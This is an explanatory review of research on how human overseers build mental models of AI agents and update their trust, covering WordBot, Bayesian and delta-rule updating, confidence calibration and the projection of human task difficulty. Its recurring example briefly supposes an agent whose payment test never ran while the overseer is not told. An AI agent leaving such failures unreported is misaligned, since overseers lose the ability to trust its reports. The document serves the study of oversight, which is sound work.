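*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) examines how people make sense of an AI, rather than of people, places and bodies as the soldiers and doctors did. In the game, one player gives single-word hints and the other guesses the target word. The AI, called WordBot, was a neural network trained on word associations, with access to a database of common knowledge.

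Knowing how the researchers had built WordBot was not enough to predict its play. Its database contained plenty about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". Gero and colleagues therefore studied its behaviour too, and proposed that an accurate model of an AI system has three components. Global behaviour is how the system works in general, such as whether it remembers earlier rounds. Knowledge distribution is how its knowledge varies by subject. For WordBot, 11 per cent of hints about food were bad, against 35 per cent of hints about places. Local behaviour covers individual moves, such as giving an antonym as a hint. For Ruth, the three components would be whether the agent remembers last week's corrections, how much worse it is at databases than at bug fixes, and what it writes when it can't run a test.

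In the first of two studies, 11 people played ten games each, alone or in pairs, while thinking aloud. The most common remarks, 18 per cent of the total, were reactions to unexpected moves. "I'm confused," said one player after receiving the hints "chill" and "hectic". Some players were slow to blame the AI. Looking back over a game, they found reasons even for hints that were plainly useless. Others blamed the AI at once and were slow to admit that they might have misread a hint. Under the data-frame model, both groups would count as preserving a frame, since the first kept seeing the AI as a clever partner and the second kept seeing it as a faulty machine.

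However, players often changed their minds when they learned the target word. Gero and colleagues conclude that people tend to revise their mental models when they meet anomalies, which is a more hopeful result than Rudolph's. But the game made revision easy, because every round ended with the right answer. A player who had called a hint senseless could see within minutes that it was an antonym. Ruth had no such feedback, since nobody was going to tell her that the payment test had never run.

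In the second study, 89 people played five or ten rounds online as the guesser, then answered questions about how WordBot worked. People who won more often had more accurate models, but those who played ten rounds did not have more accurate models than those who played five. People who won less often were more likely to believe that WordBot remembered past games, which it didn't, and that it adjusted its hints to their wrong guesses, which it rarely did.

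The study can't show whether a good model helped people win or winning helped them form one. Five more rounds is not much practice, so the lack of improvement between five and ten rounds isn't strong evidence that practice is useless. But it is what we would expect if people interpreted each new round using the frame they already had. A player who believes WordBot is responding to her guesses can find some connection between almost any guess and the next hint.

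### What makes people question a frame

A critic could say that the data-frame model explains too much, because it has a term for whatever Ruth does but doesn't predict what she will do. If she approves the fix, she has preserved her frame. If she opens the log, she has questioned it, and if she changes her mind, she has reframed.

The way Sieck and colleagues built the model adds to this worry. They reviewed incidents from firefighting, nursing and military command, and revised their categories to fit. They then concluded that the six activities were necessary and sufficient to cover those incidents, as would be expected after such revisions. The model is consistent with their finding that experts questioned their frames no more often than novices, but it would also have been consistent with the opposite finding. They acknowledge the need to specify more precisely how the six activities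 work.

Klein and colleagues maintain that the theory offers testable, non-obvious hypotheses. One is that experts and novices reason in the same way, which could have turned out false. But to predict what an overseer will do, the theory has to identify when people question a frame. Betsy Lehman and Elizabeth Veinott set out to study this.

In Lehman and Veinott (2022), *Easy Does It*, people read about ambiguous social situations and rated them. The measure of questioning was how likely they thought an unexpected outcome was, and it correlated most strongly with how easily they could come up with explanations. This suggests that doubt depends partly on being able to think of another explanation, though a correlation can't show which came first. If so, the frame account differs from one in which people simply adjust a running estimate, because a bad result should lower an estimate whether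 or not the person can think of a reason for it.

Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Questioning in sensemaking*, ran an experiment with 125 undergraduates and four short scenarios. In one, participants imagined that they usually ate lunch alone at the same burger restaurant, tried a new restaurant with colleagues, and were ill the next day. They divided 100 points between three explanations: food poisoning, a colleague's illness, and a flare-up of a chronic condition. Most points went to food poisoning. Half then read a "what if" statement asking them to suppose they had not gone to the new restaurant and had still fallen ill. The rest read an unrelated question about a presentation they were missing at work. Everyone then divided the points again.

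Across the four scenarios, people who had read a "what if" statement took an average of 25 points away from the leading explanation, compared with 5 in the other group. About 15 of those points went to the main alternative and 9 to the remaining explanation. They had received no new facts about the illness, so a model in which people change their minds only in response to outcomes would not predict the shift.

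Participants may simply have taken the statement, which pointed away from food poisoning, as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The rise in the third explanation counts slightly against this, because the statement was written to favour only the main alternative. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that people changed their judgements but not whether the new ones were more accurate. *The Question of Questioning* (Lehman, 2024) extended the work to seven studies, including tests of three ways to encourage questioning and an application to academic hiring.

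Lehman and Veinott report that the method did not work in an earlier experiment in which people had to come up with the "what if" themselves, which may be the most useful detail for oversight. If the same holds for overseers, telling Ruth to keep an open mind will achieve little. Her company could instead show the question "What if the test had never run?" on the approval screen, beside the command log. Without the log, the question would make her doubt sound fixes as readily as unsound ones.

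## Overseers keep a running estimate and correct it by its errors

A "what if" question beside the command log might make Ruth doubt her agent, and the learning account, unlike the data-frame model, puts a figure on how far her opinion should fall. It assumes that an overseer keeps an estimate of the agent's reliability, say 80 per cent, and raises it after each success and lowers it after each failure. The overseer doesn't need to know why the agent failed, and may not be aware of the estimate until a researcher asks for it.

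### What ten results are worth

Suppose Ruth gets a new agent and expects it to make 80 per cent of database changes correctly. She checks ten changes thoroughly and finds that five are flawed. How far she should lower her estimate depends on how firmly she held it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, accounts for this by treating her starting belief, or prior, as if it came from earlier observations. If her prior is worth ten observations, it counts as eight imagined successes and two failures. Adding the real results makes 13 successes in 20, so her posterior, the belief she should hold afterwards, is 65 per cent.

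In general:

posterior = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the prior estimate, S is the number of observations that estimate counts as, and c and f are the numbers of correct and failed results. This Beta-binomial model assumes that the agent's reliability stays the same and that one result does not affect the next.

Someone who moves only half as far as the formula requires stops at 72.5 per cent. Psychologists have studied this kind of under-reaction, which they call conservatism, since the 1960s. But a perfect Bayesian would also stop at 72.5 per cent if her prior were worth 30 observations, because 24 imagined successes in 30 and 5 real ones in 10 make 29 out of 40. A researcher can't tell from the final number whether Ruth under-reacted or had a firm prior, and so has to find out how firm it is before Ruth sees any results.

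One way to measure the firmness of an overseer's prior is to ask her what success rate she would expect from the agent after a single success, and after a single failure. If her prior is 80 per cent and worth ten observations, her answers should be about 82 and 73 per cent. The gap between them is always 1/(S + 1), where S is the number of observations her prior is worth, so a narrow gap means a firm prior. If her prior were worth 30 observations, the gap would be only about three points.

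### Correcting by a fixed fraction

Ruth is unlikely to do this arithmetic while she reviews code. A simpler rule uses only her current estimate and the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100 for a success and 0 for a failure. The overseer closes a fraction of the gap between her estimate and the outcome each time, and that fraction is the learning rate. This is the delta rule, also called the Rescorla–Wagner rule after a 1972 theory of conditioning. With a learning rate of 0.1, an overseer whose estimate is 80 raises it by 2 points after a success and lowers it by 8 after a failure. The failure changes her estimate more because she expected a success, even if she dislikes failures no more than she likes successes.

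When Ruth applies the Bayesian formula one result at a time, it takes the same form as the delta rule, but its learning rate shrinks. With a prior worth ten observations, the rate is 1/11 for the first result, 1/12 for the second and 1/20 for the tenth. Under the delta rule the rate stays fixed, so each new result gets the same weight however long the record is, and older results gradually count for less.

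The order of the results therefore matters under the delta rule. If Ruth's five successes come first, her estimate rises from 80 to 88 and then falls to 52. If the failures come first, it ends at 69. A Bayesian's estimate would end at 65 in either order.

Favouring recent results is sensible if the agent may have changed, and some versions of the delta rule combine a fast learning rate with a slow one. But if the agent stays the same, Ruth's estimate never settles. After 200 results, one failure could still lower her estimate from 80 to about 72, while a Bayesian would lower the same estimate by less than half a point.

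### Half speed, on average

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people's estimates with the Bayesian formula. They had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks.

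Before each task, people estimated the AI's accuracy and answered the two hypothetical questions about one success and one failure. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People's estimates moved in the right direction, but by an average of only 0.52 points for each point they would have moved under Bayesian updating. This figure rests on fewer than half of the 7,200 trials, because many people's hypothetical answers failed the strictest quality checks, for example by predicting that they would think less of the AI after a success. The results were similar, between 0.47 and 0.49, when the researchers relaxed the checks or assumed a standard prior for people whose answers had failed. However, the finding still depends on hypothetical answers that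 many participants seem to have found hard to give.

People also acted on their estimates. When an estimate was 20 points higher, the odds of delegating were roughly 40 per cent higher. Among people with the same estimate of the AI, those more confident in themselves delegated less, as Lee and Moray's operators had done with industrial controllers.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data and found that people did not change their estimate at all after 67 per cent of trials. When they did change it, they moved it by an average of 0.95 points for each point of Bayesian change, or nearly the full amount. The 240 people were therefore not each moving half as far as they should.

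Two teams of overseers can have the same average estimate but need different help. Suppose everyone on both teams starts at 80 and then sees five successes in ten. On the first team, everyone moves to 72.5. On the second, half move to 65 and half stay at 80. Training people to give more weight to evidence would suit only the first team, because half of the second team needs no help and the other half may not have taken in the results at all.

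However, a person's belief may change without their report changing. A success should move a person with a prior of 80, worth ten observations, by less than two points, and someone who rounds to the nearest five will leave the slider where it is. The figure of 0.95 may mislead in the opposite direction, because a person who lets three small changes build up before moving the slider will seem to have learned everything from the third result. Biswas and colleagues therefore present the figure as a description of the reports, not as a measure of how fast people learn.

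Rounding doesn't explain well why some people never changed their estimate during any of the three tasks. Like the other participants, they started about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy and saw results that differed just as much from their expectations. After ten trials with complete feedback, they were still about 30 points off, while the others had come within 21 points, which is still a large error.

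None of the traits the researchers examined, including knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking and general trust in automation, predicted who would not update. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was far from what they expected, and this gap was a better predictor than the traits.

A similar pattern appears when people judge single cases. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people classified images as "over 21" or "under 21" with advice from an AI. When they already thought "over 21" was more than about 62 per cent likely and the AI agreed, they hardly changed their estimate on average. They changed it more when the AI disagreed. These estimates were about the images, not the AI's reliability, but they suggest that people often treat agreement as uninformative.

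The delta rule fits these results reasonably well, since it predicts larger corrections after larger surprises, but it doesn't predict that two thirds of the corrections will be exactly zero. The frame account explains that more easily, because a person with a frame can fit most results into it and revise nothing until one clashes with it. Ten trials are too few to decide between the two accounts. Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to each person's sequence of estimates on each task, and a model with no updating fitted best in 233 of 656 sequences. But when they tested the method on artificial data, it identified the right model only 60 per cent of the time when nobody updated, and 16 per cent of the time or less for four of the other models they tested.

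### Should a good record carry over?

Participants also carried over part of their estimates from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues found that a final estimate ten points higher on one task went with an opening estimate three to four points higher on the next. Participants made little allowance for differences between the tasks. After adjusting for the previous estimate, opening estimates for grammar and pictures differed by less than three points, although the AI's true accuracy on the two tasks differed by 60 points.

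Part of this link probably comes from temperament. A person who thinks well of machines will give high numbers at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if she learned nothing from the first task. In the same experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an opening estimate about eight points higher.

The researchers also compared each person only with herself, which removes differences in temperament. The carryover then fell from three or four points in ten to 0.4, which was not statistically different from zero. But this comparison is biased against finding carryover because it uses only two transitions per person (first task to second, and second to third). If someone happens to start her second task with an unusually high estimate, she will tend to finish it high too, and her opening estimate for the third task will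 look low by comparison.

The random order of the tasks provides better evidence that experience carried over. People who had just worked with the AI on pictures, where it was right 90 per cent of the time, started the next task with estimates about five points higher than people who had just worked with it on grammar, where it was right 30 per cent of the time. The effect was modest for a 60-point difference in performance, partly because people had not fully absorbed that difference.

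Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict when the same system does all of them. Suppose half the agents a company might buy are strong and get 80 per cent right on both bookkeeping and scheduling, while the other half are weak and get 50 per cent right on both. Before seeing any work, an overseer should expect 65 per cent on either task. If the agent then gets nine out of ten bookkeeping entries right, the odds that it is a strong one rise to about 27 to 1. She should now expect about 79 per cent on scheduling rather than 65, even though she has never seen it schedule anything.

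The argument holds only if the agent's abilities are correlated. In the experiment they were not, because the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately. Participants could not have known this when they began the second task. By the third, they had seen the same assistant perform very differently on two tasks, and a rational person would have carried over less. Carryover is clearly a mistake when it persists despite such evidence. Kelly and colleagues' trivia players came closer to this mistake, because they still expected an agent's abilities to be related after seeing evidence that they were not.

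A harder problem for the learning account is that an overseer who keeps a separate estimate for each task has to decide what counts as the same task, and the delta rule doesn't specify how. Yue had no obvious reason to start a new estimate when she moved from the toy inbox to the real one, because she was still asking the agent to sort her mail.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

If an agent indicates how sure it is of each answer, an overseer can judge those answers better than she could from a single estimate of its competence per task. She then has to learn how reliable those indications are, since an AI may be overconfident, as large language models often are.

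Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this from experience. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, and said whether the AI was correct. They got immediate feedback and earned a cent for each right answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so nobody could do well by always trusting it.

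The researchers assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. In three of them, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right, but these versions differed in the best confidence cut-off for believing the AI. In the fourth, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
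| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned quickly in the first three conditions. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers at first, but only 19 per cent by the end of the experiment, which took about nine minutes.

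To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers built a model that translates the AI's stated confidence, c, into the chance a person gives it of being right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Both sides use log-odds, a scale on which a 50 per cent chance is zero, higher chances are positive and lower ones are negative. The first parameter, b, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the person's opinion of the AI whatever its confidence. The second, w, is sensitivity, which is how much that opinion changes with the AI's stated confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person accepts the AI's stated confidence unchanged. If w is negative, the person believes the AI less when it is more confident.

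At the start, average baseline trust was 0.60, so people treated a stated confidence of 50 per cent as about a 65 per cent chance of being right. By the last trial, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for the overconfident AI, so people treated the same stated confidence as about a 13 per cent chance. For the underconfident AI, it had risen to 2.5, so they treated it as about a 92 per cent chance. Sensitivity also rose in the first three conditions, from around 0.5 to nearly 3, as people found the AI's confidence was a better guide than they had assumed.

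The model learns by an extended delta rule. After each trial, it subtracts v from the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and uses this error to correct both parameters. For w, the sensitivity parameter, it first multiplies the error by the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence. A mistake at 90 per cent confidence changes sensitivity a good deal, while one at 50 per cent doesn't change it at all. This is reasonable, because people couldn't learn what other confidence scores meant from an AI that always reported 50 per cent.

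The model also allows different learning rates for right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, people lowered their baseline trust quickly after its mistakes, at a rate of 0.46, and raised it more slowly after its successes, at 0.29. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after mistakes and 0.51 after successes. Li and Steyvers conclude that people give priority to the most informative errors. That may be right, but they estimated these rates from the participants' choices, and the model does not explain how people worked out within a few minutes which errors were informative. The model matched 75 per cent of people's judgements, which shows that correction by errors can account for much of the learning, but someone who just tried different cut-offs might produce a similar curve.

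In the reversed condition, 44 per cent of people failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other conditions. Li and Steyvers defined failure as getting no more than 60 per cent right over the last 20 trials. Learners and non-learners both started by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. The learners' sensitivity fell to −2.15, meaning they came to treat higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy. The non-learners' average sensitivity ended at 0.01.

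Li and Steyvers describe the non-learners as resistant to changing their initial beliefs, and the non-learners' estimated learning rates for sensitivity are much lower. But those rates largely restate that they didn't learn. Their sensitivity began positive and ended at 0.01, which suggests that they did give up some of their initial belief. On average, they seem to have concluded that the AI's confidence didn't indicate its accuracy, without discovering that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The average could also reflect a mixture of people who still believed the scores and people who had begun to interpret them in reverse.

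If they did get stuck halfway, they resemble the participants in Sieck and colleagues' bus study, most of whom noticed that ridership had fallen but did not ask why. Someone who only adjusts a number should pass through zero and keep going, but someone who needs a new explanation may stop there until they think of one. On this reading, gradual correction works well when the overseer's basic idea of the signal is right and only the amounts are wrong, as with an overconfident AI.

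That is encouraging, because overconfidence is the more familiar fault in real systems. But Li and Steyvers made the AI's confidence an unusually clear signal to help people learn. A perfect observer could have judged the AI correctly 97 per cent of the time from its confidence alone. Few overseers can expect an agent's tone or stated confidence to be as informative.

### Errors that stand out

The simple delta rule treats every failure alike, whether the agent crashes or puts one wrong figure in a long table. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examined how well users estimate the reliability of an automated decision aid, depending on their exposure to it and how noticeable its errors are. It assessed both calibration and sensitivity, where sensitivity means something close to Lee and See's resolution.

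If people keep a running estimate, the effect of exposure should depend on how conspicuous the errors are. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in every 100 tasks, ten crashes and ten wrong figures that its overseer never notices. She will count 90 successes, and her estimate will drift towards 90 per cent when the true rate is 80. More exposure will not correct this, and if she is a Bayesian, it will make her more confident in the wrong estimate.

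### An answer after every trial

In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues and by Li and Steyvers, people found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. Biswas and colleagues gave this feedback because without it they could not have separated doubts about the AI from doubts about the task. They point out that feedback is also quick in some real work, such as coding, where the code either runs or fails. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

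Most overseers are in that position for much of their work. A database change can pass its tests and corrupt a few records that nobody opens for months. Suppose 70 of every 100 changes are sound, and only 10 of the 30 flawed ones are ever discovered. If Ruth counts every change she hears no more about as a success, she can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still conclude that the agent is right 90 per cent of the time.

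## Overseers judge an agent as they would judge a person

Most managers take into account how hard a task was when they judge someone for failing at it. If a new developer can't trace a fault that appears once a week, his manager will probably forgive him, but if he misreads a figure on a chart, she may start to doubt all his work. According to the projection account, people judge AI the same way. They assume that what is hard for people is hard for the machine, and that one underlying ability governs how well it does at everything. Under the simplest learning rule, by contrast, Ruth lowers her estimate of the agent by the same amount whether it fails at a trivial task or at one that most of her colleagues would fail.

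### When skill is uneven

These invented scores show how often two developers and an agent succeed at four tasks, with the task people find easiest at the top:

| Task | Weak developer | Strong developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a figure off a chart | 90% | 99% | 70% |
| Fix a simple bug | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| Speed up a slow database query | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Trace a fault that appears once a week | 5% | 50% | 90% |

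Ruth doesn't know the agent's scores. She assumes it resembles one of the two developers and thinks each equally likely. Then she sees it misread a chart. The weak developer misreads charts ten times as often as the strong one, so she now thinks there is a 91 per cent chance that the agent is like the weak developer. She expects it to trace about 9 per cent of the weekly faults, but it would actually trace 90 per cent.

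If she had first seen the agent trace one of those faults, she would have made the opposite mistake. The strong developer succeeds at this ten times as often as the weak one, so she would have expected the agent to read 98 per cent of charts correctly and had little reason to check them. She would have learned much less from seeing it fail, because even the strong developer fails half the time.

Ruth's reasoning is a rough version of item response theory, the exam-scoring method that Kelly and colleagues applied to people's estimates of an AI's scores. The theory gives each person an ability, a, and each question a difficulty, d, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

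p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If ability is two units higher, the chance is 88 per cent, and if it is two units lower, 12 per cent. Examiners see only the answers, so they estimate the abilities and difficulties that best explain them. A question most people miss gets a high difficulty, and a person who answers such questions correctly gets a high ability. In this basic version, the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. No single ability can describe the agent in the table if the difficulties come from people's scores.

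Dreyfuss and Raux built their model of how people judge AI on this theory. In their model, a success is better evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and a failure is better evidence of low ability when the task is easy. They then add projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a person judges what is hard for the AI entirely by what is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by supposing that people start by assuming the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people, then pick up unreliable hints about what is hard for the AI. The less reliable the hints, the closer λ is to 1, so people who know little about an AI system should project the most.

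### Guessing ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the account with their 414 school mathematics questions. ChatGPT 3.5's success on these questions was unrelated to how hard they were for humans, measured by the share of people who got each one wrong. In one experiment, 911 people each answered ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of a small bonus.

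The average estimate of ChatGPT's score was 80 per cent, close to its true score of 82. But estimates fell from about 90 per cent on the easiest questions to 65 per cent on the hardest, while ChatGPT got roughly 80 per cent right at every level of difficulty. In Lee and See's terms, these people were well calibrated on average but had poor specificity.

Estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply with difficulty as estimates for a person. People may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought machines were better at mathematics in general. The second explanation seems to account for much of the gap, because among the tenth of participants most optimistic about the random person, estimates for that person fell about as steeply as estimates for ChatGPT.

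To see how beliefs change, Dreyfuss and Raux had each participant estimate the agent's chance of answering one hard question correctly, see its result on a different question, and then estimate again. A ChatGPT success on a question that 87 per cent of people missed raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on one that only 7 per cent missed. Failures on easy questions lowered estimates by only about 5 points more than failures on hard ones, over a slightly narrower range of difficulty.

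Beliefs about ability may not fully explain the larger effect for successes. As Dreyfuss and Raux point out, people may also generalise directly between similar questions. Participants were always estimating performance on a hard question, so a success on another hard question was also relevant because of its similarity. After failures, the two influences would work against each other, which could explain the smaller effect.

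### One ability or several?

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly and colleagues test more directly whether people think an AI has a single ability. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI system. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human teammates.

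Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and a person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this gap, but after 16 sets people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

In Kelly and colleagues' item response analysis, a model with a separate ability for each topic predicted people's estimates better than a model with only one, for both human and AI teammates, so people do not literally assume a single ability. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the real patterns were nearly the same. In this respect, they went beyond judging the AI as they would judge a person. This expectation may also help explain why people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their opinion of an AI from one task to the next.

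The experiment also produced some evidence against projection. Kelly and colleagues compared two models of how people estimate a teammate's score. In one, people use their own sense of which questions are hard and adjust only for the teammate's overall ability. In the other, they judge separately which questions are hard for the teammate. Among participants who received feedback, the first model fitted better for human teammates and the second for AI.

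But among people who received no feedback, the first model fitted slightly better for AI as well. Perhaps people start from what they find difficult themselves and rely on that less as they see results, as Dreyfuss and Raux's formula would suggest. The differences in fit were small, though, and the two conditions involved different people.

### From one answer to another

An overseer often has to decide whether one good answer is a reason to trust the agent with something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such decisions. Each time, a participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. Vafa and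 colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the link between what people see and what they then expect.

People did not change their estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimate. On average, it predicted a 46 per cent chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one.

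Some of BERT's predictions closely match the ability-and-difficulty model. For example, BERT predicted that people would probably not change their expectations for a complex chemistry question if the AI correctly answered a basic question about colour, but probably would if it got the colour question wrong. Other predictions fit less well with the idea of one ability for everything. A right answer about a television comedy had little effect on what people expected in arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely related than others.

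This way of generalising can make a more capable model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind, so the second is at least as good on every question. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of work, and if there are equal amounts of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who has worked out that the first model can do only arithmetic will give it nothing else and get no wrong answers.

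The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each model on how well its right and wrong answers matched people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, and gave wrong answers more weight when the stakes were higher. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, for a user who would rely on a model when more than 50 per cent confident in it. It had the lowest score, 0.379, for a user who required 99 per cent confidence, while the much smaller Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

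The difference is small, and it depends on BERT's predictions rather than on people using the models. All eight models are also long out of date, but the calculus example remains relevant because it applies to any model that fails where its successes would lead people to trust it.

### All or nothing

Projection can also affect which work an organisation gives to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that has some tasks humans find easy and some they find hard, and can give each kind to people or to AI. They prove that a firm which projects fully will never settle on using AI for only one kind, even when that would be best. If the AI beats people at the hard tasks, the firm infers that the AI is more able than they are and gives it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse than people, the firm infers that it is less able and stops using it for both. A firm that uses no AI can always stay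 that way, because it gets no results that might change its mind.

In one experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI on mathematics questions and saw the result of each choice. The person was right 78 per cent of the time on easy questions and 23 per cent on hard ones, while the AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. Choosing the person for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 from choosing the AI for everything.

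For half the participants, the AI had a human-like logo and the name Morgan, and for the other half it was a "black box" described without any reference to a human. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent chose AI for everything, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. The best choice was made by 55 per cent of the Morgan group and 73 per cent of the black-box group.

However, a participant could have chosen AI for everything without projecting. Someone who tried people and the AI 15 times each on the easy questions would have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing the AI do at least as well. This doesn't explain the difference between the groups, which remained after the researchers adjusted for the black-box group's lower initial expectations. But the samples were small, and in an earlier sample of 309 people the black-box description reduced full adoption without making the best choice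 more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think those participants misjudged which questions people found harder, so they labelled the two sets "grade school" and "high school" the second time.

### Strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. It compares a user's question with a list of prepared questions and gives the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. If a user asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

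In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. One group saw mistakes that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable for a human, while the other saw less reasonable mistakes in equally useless answers. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 per cent further in the second group than in the first, and trust fell 75 per cent further. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the second group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of the first. Only 1.3 per cent of the second group then used Dewey, compared with 3.3 per cent of the first, though these percentages represent roughly 6 and 15 people.

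All the mistakes came from the same chatbot, so the two groups reached different conclusions about one system. This doesn't make the parents unreasonable, because they didn't know how Dewey chose its answers, and chatbots that make stranger mistakes may well be worse than others.

A newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect on behaviour. In it, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that each success would earn them 50 cents.

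The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. On a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. The number of errors therefore affected reliance more than the kind of error, as we would expect if people keep a running estimate.

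One possible reason is that participants saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, so they had less need to infer its overall ability from the kind of mistake it made. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had seen only one result when they revised their estimates. Anthis and colleagues propose that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People trust a calculator, for example, even though it can't hold a conversation. An overseer who has seen only a few of an agent's results and no summary of its error rate is probably more likely to project.

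### Do people expect an AI's streaks to continue?

If people judge an AI as they would a person, they might interpret its streaks the same way. In some settings, people expect a skilled performer's run of successes to continue, a belief known as the hot hand. With dice or coins, they tend to expect a run to end, which is the gambler's fallacy.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. Some participants learned that the sequences came from an AI predicting share prices, some that they came from a person doing the same, and some that they came from dice. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

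The 810 people in the analysis were 61 percentage points more likely to count on a success from a human forecaster after a sequence of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures. The difference was 56 points for the AI and 30 for dice. The gap between the human and the AI was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test.

To isolate the effect of streaks, the researchers compared each sequence with its reverse, so that the same successes came early in one and late in the other. When the successes came late, people were about 14 points less likely to expect another success from the dice. The order made almost no difference for the AI or the human forecaster, although the regression showed a slight tendency to expect the AI's streaks to reverse.

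People therefore treated the AI's streaks much like a person's, but they did not expect either to continue. This supports the projection account only weakly, since it may show only that people distinguish forecasters from dice. The result also fits poorly with the delta rule, which predicts more confidence after late successes. But participants saw all eight outcomes at once, and an overseer who sees outcomes one at a time might react differently to a streak.

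### Is human difficulty a reasonable first guess?

Most users know little about how an AI system works or whether its training included tasks like theirs, so they start from human performance, which they know well. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that this projection is an error. Learning about each task separately avoids false assumptions but takes longer, and an overseer whose agent does fifty kinds of work would need results from all fifty. Whether projection is worth the risk depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for the AI match those that are hard for people.

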